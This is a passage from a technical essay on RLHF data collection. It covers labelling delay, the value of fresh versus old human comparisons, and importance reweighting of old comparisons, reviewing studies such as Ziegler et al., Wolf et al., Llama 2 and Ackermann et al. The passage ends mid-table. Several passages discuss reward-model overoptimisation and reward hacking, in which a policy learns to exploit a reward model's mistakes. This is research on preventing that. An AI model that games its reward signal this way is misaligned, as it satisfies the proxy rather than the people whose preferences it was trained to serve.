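Shortening the labelling delay more than proportionally reduces the gap between the policy that produced the labelled samples and the current policy. If the policy kept moving in the same direction, a constant delay of one day would leave a gap of about 1.4 nats, while a delay of two days would leave 5.8 nats, four times as much.

The developer could instead pause training until the labels arrive. If it paused for eight days after each of the first four days of training, to get labels and a new reward model, every reward model would be used within about 1.4 nats of the policy whose responses people had judged. But five days of training would then take 37. Faster hardware does not solve this, because on 320 GPUs the run would take one day, and a one-day wait for labels would be as bad as a five-day wait was before.

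### What labellers believe about the model

Labellers' beliefs about a model can also be out of date. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people judge an action partly by what they expect the system to do next. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly but much worse for one that sometimes swerves. A labeller who overrates the car will prefer the cliff road, and training on that label may teach the car to take a road it cannot drive safely.

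They first tested the idea in a simulation in which an agent crossed a grid with a cliff and sometimes moved at random. Simulated labellers chose between paths according to how reliable they assumed the agent to be. When half the agent's moves were random, labels based on the correct assumption led to an average score of −7.4, against −8.5 when labellers assumed a perfect agent. For a perfect agent, the correct assumption led to a score of 7.9, against 3.5 when labellers assumed that half its moves were random. But when 10% of moves were random, the correct assumption led to a lower score than assuming a perfect agent, 1.5 against 3.1.

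In a subsequent study with people, one group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence.

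The study therefore shows that beliefs can change labels, but not that they badly distort ordinary labelling. It may also apply less to chatbots than to cars. A written answer is usually complete when an annotator judges it, so the annotator has less reason to guess what the model will do next. Beliefs should matter more when people judge one step of a long task, such as an agent's first changes to a large program.

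Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers examples of the current policy's behaviour before they start, and again as the policy changes. This costs little, since the developer only has to run the policy. The examples have to be representative, because a flattering selection would bias the labels.

Ziegler and colleagues had a related problem when they asked labellers to rate samples from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing samples, so a 7 late in the run was not equivalent to a 7 at the start. Asking people to choose the best of several samples avoids comparing scores given weeks apart.

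### Which delays money can shorten

Money helps most when the delay comes from having too few annotators. At five minutes each, 10,000 comparisons take 833 hours, which is about a week for 20 people and half a day for 200. A large contract can also move a customer up the vendor's queue. Speed also depends on where annotators are hired. Bai and colleagues got about 80% of their data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people worked much faster than on the freelancing site Upwork. But Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, which helped them encourage careful work.

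Extra money takes longer to speed up collection when annotators need training or rare skills. Even Meta took 14 weeks to reach its largest batch of comparisons. A higher offer may help one developer hire scarce experts sooner, but it can't quickly increase the number of experts.

The steps must happen in the same order whatever the budget. Annotators cannot compare a policy's responses until that policy exists, and the next policy cannot benefit until they have finished and the developer has retrained the reward model. More annotators can divide a batch among themselves, but each comparison still takes someone several minutes to read. Calibration is also sequential, because the customer must see the first batch before correcting the instructions for the second.

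Statistical methods can make better use of labels that arrive late. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies learning from comparisons whose results arrive after random delays. Learning only from the results that have arrived can bias the system, so the proposed algorithms weight each of these results by one divided by its probability of having arrived by then. For example, a result with a 50% chance of arriving in time counts double. The algorithms did better than the alternatives at choosing prompts for language models, but the paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

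The fastest feedback comes from people who are already using the product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, needed about five hours to collect users' reactions to its Composer model, train on them, test the result and release a new version. For its Tab model, which suggests the next edit, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step. This was possible because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and users accepted or rejected suggestions as part of their work. But these users weren't comparing responses, because they never saw the alternatives, and they may have accepted code that turned out to be wrong. Cursor calls the signal from Composer's users noisy and says it needs large batches to make progress.

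## What fresh comparisons add

The argument for paying for fresh comparisons is that a reward model learns more from the current policy's samples than from the original policy's. Ziegler and colleagues tested this in their 2019 project with two training runs that received the same number of human labels, but at different times.

### 60,000 labels, early or late

In one run, people labelled only samples from the original language model, and the researchers trained a single reward model on all the labels before reinforcement learning began. In the other, people kept labelling the policy's samples as it trained. Each run used 60,000 labels. Three labellers then compared the two policies' summaries of each of 1,024 texts. The policy trained with continuous labelling won 64% to 36% on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, and 65% to 35% on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles. Under the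 Bradley–Terry model, these results imply a score gap of about 0.6. The paper's introduction gives the TL;DR figure as 71% and does not explain the difference.

Continuous collection made almost no difference to the style tasks, where each run used 5,000 labels. It tied with early collection on cheerful story continuations and won 52% to 48% on vivid description. But these tasks left little room for improvement. Policies with 20,000 early labels beat those with 5,000 by only 52% to 48% and 53% to 47%. The researchers also kept the style policies within about 10 nats of the original model, so the reward model never scored responses very unlike its training data.

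With 1,024 texts, the margin of error on the summarisation results is about 3 percentage points, so the labellers clearly preferred one policy's summaries to the other's. However, each policy came from a single training run, and two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies. In the project's other results on TL;DR, the policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 15,000 by 79% to 21% but lost to one with 30,000 by 60% to 40%. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so luck can probably shift a result by 10 points or more. If luck alone had decided the test of continuous collection, continuous collection would still have won on both datasets one time in four.

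Ziegler and colleagues also measured ROUGE, the overlap in wording between a summary and one written by a person. Continuous collection scored about 3 points higher on news articles and 0.1 higher on TL;DR. They warn that this gap may be largely noise, since repeating runs with human labellers to check it was too expensive.

The judges and labellers came from the same workforce and followed the same instructions. The judges preferred the continuous policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news. They liked the first three sentences of the text even more than the policy's summary. The win rates therefore measure how well each policy met these labellers' standard, which favoured copying. There is also some sign of a real improvement, since the researchers noticed that the policy with early labels often summarised Reddit posts inaccurately.

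Continuous collection was also at a disadvantage, because its first reward model was trained on far fewer labels. The test is moderate evidence that a developer who plans to buy 60,000 labels for a hard task should spread the purchases over training. It does not show how much a developer who already has 60,000 old labels would gain by buying more.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated purchases of preference data. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on the results, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

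The policy was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. Using such small models made it practical to repeat most experiments with eight random seeds, so luck matters much less here than in the 2019 test. The KL penalty was 0.0001, 500 times weaker than Ackermann and colleagues' default of 0.05, so the policies could move very far from the supervised model. This exposed the reward models' errors.

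By the fourth round, the researchers had 4,000 comparisons, 1,000 from each of four successive policies. They tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

| Data for the fourth reward model | Newest comparisons | Older comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 0 | Much better than the first round at high KL divergence |
| Equal sample from every round | 250 | 750 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
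| Everything pooled | 1,000 | 3,000 | Best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |

In these runs, the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model every round. They plotted the gold score against KL divergence. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy collapsed and its gold score fell below zero. In the fourth round, the policies' gold scores stayed above zero with all three kinds of data. Pooling was already ahead in the second round.

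Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest round, which suggests that old comparisons can still be useful, but the evidence is weak because the latest-only runs had just four seeds. A likely reason for the advantage is that each restarted policy first produces responses like those in the oldest comparisons and only later produces responses like those in the newest. The latest round mostly contains responses from the end of the previous policy's training, so a reward model trained on that round alone has few examples of earlier responses.

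Pooling gave the reward model more responses to the same instructions, since the prompts did not change between rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried a version of sampling in which each prompt appeared only once. That version did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

The researchers also tested whether keeping old reward models could replace keeping old comparisons. With the smaller reward models, averaging either the scores or the weights of all the models trained so far was no better than using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or using the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling did by the fourth round. But both methods require several reward models to score every response during reinforcement learning, while pooling requires only one, and the extra training for pooling costs little compared with human labels.

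Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whichever method the researchers used. Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. The two distributions became more alike as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. New comparisons made the reward model reliable over a wider range of responses, but the policy could still move outside that range.

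### More labels, newer samples and a restarted policy

A developer who runs another round usually gets more labels, newer samples and a restarted policy all at once, and can easily credit the newer samples with an improvement that came from one of the other two changes. Some pairs of runs by Wolf and colleagues come close to separating these effects, though that was not the researchers' aim.

Pooling and sampling differ mainly in the number of labels. In the fourth round, both drew equally from all four policies, but pooling used 4,000 comparisons and sampling used 1,000. Pooling did better, so more comparisons help even when the mix of old and new stays the same. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding, cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation.

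Comparing the first round with the latest-only version of the fourth shows the effect of newer samples. Each reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, and each policy started from the supervised model. Only the fourth-round policy avoided the collapse beyond 200 nats, so newer samples help even without a larger training set. However, the developer needs three earlier rounds of labels to produce the policy that generates those samples, and the latest-only method then discards those 3,000 labels.

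Two sets of runs sampled equally from every round but started the policy differently. When the researchers restarted it from the supervised model, it improved each round. When they continued training the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Its responses had also become less varied, which limited the alternatives available during reinforcement learning.

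As a compromise, the researchers started each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's weights before and after training. This method improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but it could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the previous policy had learned. It takes computation, but a developer whose policy has gone wrong does not need to buy any comparisons to do it.

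In the 2019 test, Ziegler and colleagues kept training the same policy while they updated the reward model, so restarting cannot explain the advantage of continuous collection. This makes their test a useful complement to Wolf and colleagues' study, although its results are noisy.

In the simulation, Wolf and colleagues also never trained a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's responses, all bought at the start, so their results cannot show whether four small rounds are better than one large early purchase. Ackermann and colleagues' proof gives a reason to expect that they are, because more data from the supervised model does not necessarily make a reward model accurate for later policies. But the proof does not establish how large the difference would be at this scale.

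### Diminishing returns

For most of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried, gains shrank after three rounds, partly because later batches add proportionally less data. When a developer pools equal batches, the second doubles the dataset, the third enlarges it by half and the fourth by a third. In the scaling result described earlier, performance grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 would improve it by 4.9%, the next 1,000 by 2.6% and the next by 1.8%. This rule ignores any benefit from newer samples, so it only shows how quickly the benefit of adding more comparisons shrinks.

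The first round may also have been unusually weak. It supplied only 1,000 comparisons, about half of what Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Their models were different, so the threshold may not apply exactly. Still, a second round would probably help a developer who starts with 50,000 comparisons less than it did here.

With human labels, each later round would cost as much as the earlier ones but add less. The benefit also depends on how far the developer lets the policy move. Pooling helped mainly between 50 and 200 nats, so it would help less with a policy that stays within 50. Anthropic usually kept its 2022 policies below 100 nats.

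The point at which returns diminish probably also depends on model size. Wolf and colleagues' larger reward models consistently outperformed the smaller ones, so reward model capacity may have been part of the limit. Meta used much larger models and hundreds of times more comparisons for Llama 2, and its results suggest that improvement can continue for longer.

### Llama 2's accuracy over 14 batches

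Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection as the weekly batches arrived. The *Llama 2* paper reports that accuracy generally rose with more data and larger models, and had not levelled off after 14 batches and 1.4 million comparisons. Meta tested the models on 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch. The final helpfulness model matched the annotators' choices on 63.2% of the held-out helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or said they were unsure. Since the responses became harder to tell apart over the project, average accuracy may understate how much the reward models improved.

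These results cannot separate the effect of new samples from that of additional labels, because every batch supplied both. Meta could have separated them by training one reward model on early comparisons and another on an equal number of late ones, then testing both on the latest policy's responses. Meta also restarted from the base model for each new RLHF version, so the policies' progress combines the effects of the restarts, the new samples and the additional labels.

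Meta began with about 1.5 million public comparisons, mostly of answers people had posted on Stack Exchange, and kept them in its training data after its own annotators had produced almost as many new ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this as an example of combining a fixed dataset with new batches. Meta found no sign that the public data harmed the reward model, and thought they might help it generalise and make it harder to exploit.

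Old samples also helped train the policy. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each new policy only on the highest-scoring responses from the version before. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored its policies with a second reward model, trained on a broad range of public comparisons. The two models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggests that regular updates to the first model may be the reason. This is a guess, because there was no policy trained on a fixed reward model to compare against.

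Meta's annotators also compared responses from the new policy with responses from the previous one. This showed Meta, at no extra cost, whether the new version was better, and it made the samples more varied. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly offered two samples from the original model and two from the current policy in some of their questions. Including old samples in a batch of fresh comparisons can also reveal faults that all the new samples share, such as the padding in the kettle example.

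*RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the Meta and Anthropic projects as showing that repeated collection can significantly improve a model. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's models trained with weekly updates to those trained only on the earlier data. But *RLHF Workflow* also notes that the two companies' data, models and training details are not fully accessible, so outside researchers cannot rerun the experiments changing one factor at a time.

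### Matching the reward model to the policy

Meta assumed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that this holds only up to a point. In most of their benchmark's tests, a reward model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They used PPO to train the same policy, an early version of the Allen Institute for AI's open model Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training, and they measured it again afterwards.

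| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different family | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same family, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark accuracy made almost no difference to how well the resulting policy scored. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, while one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, came from a different family and improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

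When Malik and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of 16 responses from the untrained policy, those from the different family did better than any of the matched ones. Choosing among 16 responses moves the output less than 2 nats from the original policy, whereas PPO can move it much further. A reward model may therefore rank the current policy's responses well but still work poorly for training.

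Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, cites it as evidence that on-policy data, in the looser sense, is important for RLHF. That evidence is indirect. The largest drop came when the researchers built the reward model on a different model, even with the same training comparisons. Changing the comparisons had a smaller effect, and because both the prompts and the responses changed, it is unclear which mattered.

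The experiment also doesn't test whether comparisons need to be recent. None of the reward models received new comparisons during PPO, yet the nine matched ones improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Two of the nine were built on a later version of Tulu, already trained with reinforcement learning, and they did no better than those built on the starting policy. A single round of well-matched data can evidently improve a policy. But Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their figures would not show a decline later in training.

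A developer can also fix the mismatch between model families without paying annotators. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a successful reward model's training recipe rather than using the finished model. A developer with good comparisons but a reward model from the wrong family can train a new reward model on the same comparisons, starting from a copy of their own policy.

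## Reweighting old comparisons to fit the current policy

In theory, a developer can also correct for changes in the policy by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons and giving more weight to those whose responses the policy has become more likely to produce. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and use it when their data come from one population but their question is about another.

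In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues based a training method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling on this idea, because they consider new comparisons costly and time-consuming to collect. The method retrains the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the same comparisons each time. It did much better than standard training in their experiments, but there are good reasons to doubt that the reweighting caused the improvement.

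### The weight of a comparison

If both responses come from the old policy, the probability of collecting a comparison with prompt $x$, chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ is

$$P(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

where the last factor is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. For comparisons of the current policy's responses, the formula is the same with $\pi_{\text{new}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The importance weight is the new probability divided by the old one. The factors for the prompt and the person's choice cancel, which leaves

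$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Reweighting multiplies the reward model's loss on each old comparison by the current policy's probability of giving that pair of responses, divided by the old policy's. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to give the chosen response and half as likely to give the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On average, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

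Suppose the old policy answered the kettle question in 40 words 90% of the time and in 80 words 10% of the time, while the current policy uses 80 words 80% of the time. Treating all answers of the same length as interchangeable, the weights are:

| Comparison | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 40-word answers | 81% | 0.05 | 4% |
| One of each | 18% | 1.8 | 32% |
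| Two 80-word answers | 1% | 64 | 64% |

The last column matches what a developer would get by sampling from the current policy. But 10 of the 1,000 old comparisons now carry 64% of the weight, so a few careless labels among them could skew the reward model.

### What the correction assumes

Like the proof described earlier, the correction assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, then with enough data the weights would only add noise.

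The old policy must also be able to produce every response that the current one can, a condition known as shared support. Language models always meet this condition formally, because they give every possible response some probability above zero. But a real collection contains no examples of responses that the old policy almost never gave, such as the 300-word kettle answer. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a related result, a limit on the reward model's error that includes a term for the mismatch between the preference data and the policy's responses. It suggests reducing that term by collecting data closer to what the policy produces.

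Calculating the weights requires the old policy's probability for each response. A developer who kept the supervised model can compute these probabilities, but usually can't for public data from other companies' models. Comparisons pooled from several rounds would need probabilities from each earlier policy. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave data from several policies to future work.

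Finally, people must judge a given pair of responses the same way whichever policy produced it and whenever they see it. Otherwise the factor for the person's choice would not cancel. If labellers' standards or expectations of the model change, the old labels are wrong for the new situation and reweighting cannot correct them. The mix of prompts must also stay the same. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weights for a different problem, in which the data a model receives after release differ from its training data.

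### The error bound

Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the weighted reward model can be than the best one possible for the current policy. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess loss is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

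The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily a model of this type can fit random labels. Both it and the other term shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. With unlimited comparisons, the weighted reward model therefore becomes as good as possible for the current policy, whereas an unweighted one may not.

With limited data, the bound depends heavily on the largest weight, $W$. Multiplying $W$ by 10 makes the second term 10 times larger, and bringing it back down takes 100 times as many comparisons. If scores stay between −2 and 2 and the developer has 278,496 comparisons, the number in the paper's summarisation experiments, the second term at 95% confidence is about 0.02 when all the weights are 1. When the largest weight is 34, the term reaches 0.69, the loss of a reward model that gives every response the same score, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

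The proof also assumes that the current policy is fixed in advance. In practice, the policy has been trained against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so the weights depend on the data they are applied to. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate reward model does not guarantee the best policy.

### Training in stages

Ideally, a developer would recompute the weights and retrain the reward model after every change to the policy, but this would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages instead:

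1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons, all with equal weight.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute each old comparison's weight under the current policy, and retrain the reward model with those weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, then return to step 2.

They move the reference because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The first reward model should be most accurate near the supervised model, but a reweighted one should be most accurate near the current policy. They also reset PPO's optimiser and its value network, which estimates expected reward, because both have adapted to the previous reward model.

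Reweighting adds a modest amount of computation. For a model with 1 billion parameters on eight A100 chips, computing the weights took about 10 minutes and retraining the reward model took 42. With two retrainings, the whole run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard PPO.

The method avoids buying new labels, but the experiments began with 278,496 pairs of summaries that a gold model had already labelled. At $1 each, human labels for these pairs would cost more than most of the collections described earlier.

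### Results

The main experiments tested policies on summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The policies came from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The gold model compared each policy's output with a reference answer from the dataset, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

| Task and model | Supervised model | DPO | PPO | One reweighting | Two reweightings |
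|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. Training for the 6.9B policy used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value network.

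The 10.7-point gain for Pythia 1B summaries is the most reliable result, because the researchers repeated the whole process with three random seeds. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the new method. Longer training does not explain the gain, since on summaries PPO had as many samples as the version with two reweightings.

Every other row is a single run. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, is probably due more to a poor PPO result than to the new method, because PPO did much worse there than on the smaller Pythia model. On the chatbot task, the method gained only 3.2 and 3.4 points over PPO and beat DPO by 1.9 points with Qwen. It also beat the researchers' own version of Reward Learning on Policy, a self-labelling method, in all four settings where they tried both.

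The researchers then varied the setup, using Pythia 1B on summaries with one seed for each run. With smaller sets of comparisons, from 25,000 to 200,000, the method still beat PPO, but DPO beat both when there was little data. A developer with few comparisons might therefore do better without a reward model.

When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after one reweighting and 70.4% after two. GPT-4.1 nano was slightly biased towards whichever summary came first, so the researchers showed it each test pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. The method evidently does not depend on one gold model, though neither labeller was human.

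Further reweightings helped less. In one series of runs, the win rate was 71.7% after two reweightings, 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four. The responses also became slightly less varied. When Qwen answered the same chatbot prompt 20 times, its answers had 11.9 distinct meanings on average after PPO and 11.3 after two reweightings.

### How quickly the comparisons lose their value

As the policy moves, a few comparisons come to hold most of the weight. Effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an estimate about as precise as the weighted ones do:

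$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

This gives $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one comparison has all the weight. In the kettle example, 1,000 comparisons count as about 24.

For language models, the log of a response's probability ratio is a sum of one term per token, so a simple assumption is that it follows a normal distribution across the old policy's responses, with variance $s^2$. The ratio must average 1 over those responses because both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so the log-ratio has mean $-s^2/2$. The KL divergence $D$ of the current policy from the old one is then $s^2/2$, so the log-ratio has mean $-D$ and variance $2D$.

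A comparison contains two independent responses, so its log-weight has mean $-2D$ and variance $4D$. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is $e^{4D}$, and therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-4D}.$$

After the policy moves 1 nat, 100,000 comparisons count as about 1,800. After 2 nats they count as 34, and after 3 the formula gives less than one. At 10 nats, a typical comparison has a weight of about two billionths, while the largest of the 100,000 weights is around 2,000, so training would depend almost entirely on a handful of labels.

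By this formula, once the policy has moved 1.2 nats, 278,496 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 2,000, which is Gao and colleagues' threshold for a useful reward model. Choosing the best of eight responses would move the policy about that far, and reinforcement learning often moves it tens of nats.

Effective sample size may be too pessimistic, because a few enormous weights can dominate it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that an accurate estimate generally takes about $e^{\text{KL}}$ samples. The divergence doubles for a pair of responses, so a reward model would need about $e^{2D}$ comparisons, where $D$ is the divergence for one response. By this measure, 100,000 comparisons would be enough for a $D$ of up to about 5.8 nats, but 10 nats would require 485 million.

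Even 5.8 nats is optimistic because, as *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) explains, the full theorem guarantees accuracy only with $e^t$ times as many samples, where $t$ must be large enough to allow for the spread of the log-weights. At 5.8 nats, the standard deviation of the log-weights is nearly 5, so $e^t$ could be in the thousands. The two measures give different limits for exact weights, but both limits are well below how far reinforcement learning usually moves a policy.

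### Flattened weights

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes two ways around the problem: collect more samples, or choose a target distribution closer to the one that produced the data. Ackermann and colleagues chose a closer target by raising each weight to a small power, $w^\eta$, with $\eta = 0.001$. A log-ratio of 100 then gives a weight of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, instead of $e^{100}$.

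This almost eliminates the variance. Under the same normal assumption, the effective sample size becomes $n\,e^{-4\eta^2 D}$. The table shows the result for 100,000 comparisons.

| KL divergence | Exact weights | $\eta = 0.03$ | $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1,800 | 99,600 | 100,000 |
| 2 nats | 34 | 99,300 | 99,999 |
| 10 nats | Less than 1 | 96,500 | 99,996 |
| 36 nats | Less than 1 | 87,800 | 99,986 |

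After flattening, the comparisons keep their value because their weights hardly differ. At 36 nats, flattening reduces the standard deviation of the log-weights from 12 to 0.012, so most comparisons have weights within 1 or 2% of one another.

Flattening also changes which policy the reward model is corrected for. Weighting the old comparisons by $w^\eta$ makes them represent responses from a policy with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\eta}\,\pi_{\text{new}}^{\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.001$, this policy is one thousandth of the way from the old policy to the new one on a log scale. If the current policy has moved 36 nats, the intermediate policy has moved about 0.00004 nats. The proof that the weighted reward model becomes as good as possible for the current policy therefore does not apply to the version used with language models. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that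 flattening introduces some bias.

The main experiments also limited the weights in a second way. Before flattening, the researchers divided the new probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10. Since $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023, no weight could exceed 1 by more than 0.23%. Weights could still fall well below 1. If a pair of old responses were extremely improbable under the current policy, with a log-ratio of −500, its weight would be 0.61. Real log-ratios may include such extremes, which the assumption of a normal distribution would miss, so the weights may have varied more than the table suggests.

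Ackermann and colleagues use an exponent of $\eta = 0.001$, which is several times smaller than the value needed to turn the weight into an average ratio per token. Their chatbot responses have 106 tokens, so averaging over one response would need an exponent of about 0.009, and averaging over both would need about 0.005. They say, as a rule of thumb, that 0.001 roughly gives this average.

They did try stronger weights for Pythia 1B summaries, without the mixture and with one reweighting:

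| Exponent $\eta$ | Factor for a log-ratio of 100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

PPO won 64.4% in the same test, so every setting beat it. If reweighting were the main source of the gain, the win rate should have risen with the strength of the weights, but it did not. Exponents of 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same result. The results do not include the obvious baseline, an exponent of zero, which would give every comparison the same weight.

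The toy task described earlier, in which the policy picks a point in a square, is a better test of the principle because Ackermann and colleagues used exact weights, without flattening. The reweighted reward model became more accurate near the current policy, and after three stages the policy was close to the best possible. But the initial policy had chosen points all over the square, so the old data already covered the areas that later policies chose. Old comparisons rarely cover a language model's later responses so well.

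### Where the gain came from

The method makes several changes at once, and the researchers tested two of them separately. In one run they reset the value network and optimiser but kept everything else as in PPO. In another they kept the first reward model throughout and moved only the KL reference. Each result comes from a single seed, using Pythia 1B on summarisation.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
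| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighting | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweightings | 71.7% |

Moving the reference without changing the reward model accounts for 7.9 of the full method's 12.1-point gain, or about two thirds. If the effects add up, the new reward models contributed at most the remaining 4.2 points here. With one reweighting, the difference is only 1.1 points. The paper does not specify how many times the run with the original reward model moved its reference, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer.

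Either difference could be due to chance, since PPO's win rate varied by 2.7 points between seeds in the main experiment. However, those runs also used different supervised models and comparisons.

Even if the 4.2-point gain is real, it may not come from the weights. Retraining produces a new reward model, which may make different mistakes from the first even when it learns from the same comparisons. By then the policy has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes, and some of those exploits may not work on the new model. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would separate this effect from reweighting and would need only one more run, but none of the experiments in the main text or the appendices does this.

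Another result fits poorly with the theory. If the weights were correcting an out-of-date reward model, retraining it more often should help. But the method did better with 100,000 samples between retrainings than with 50,000, 25,000 or 10,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the value network is inaccurate for about the first 20,000 samples after each reset. Their explanation is plausible, but it again suggests that the weights matter less than the other parts of the procedure.

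In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers studied the moving reference by itself. They trained policies with GRPO on the same summarisation task, with the same gold model and number of comparisons, and never retrained the reward model. The table shows their win rates beside those from the 2025 paper.

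| Model | 2025: PPO, then two reweightings | 2026: GRPO, then a moving reference only |
|---|---|---|
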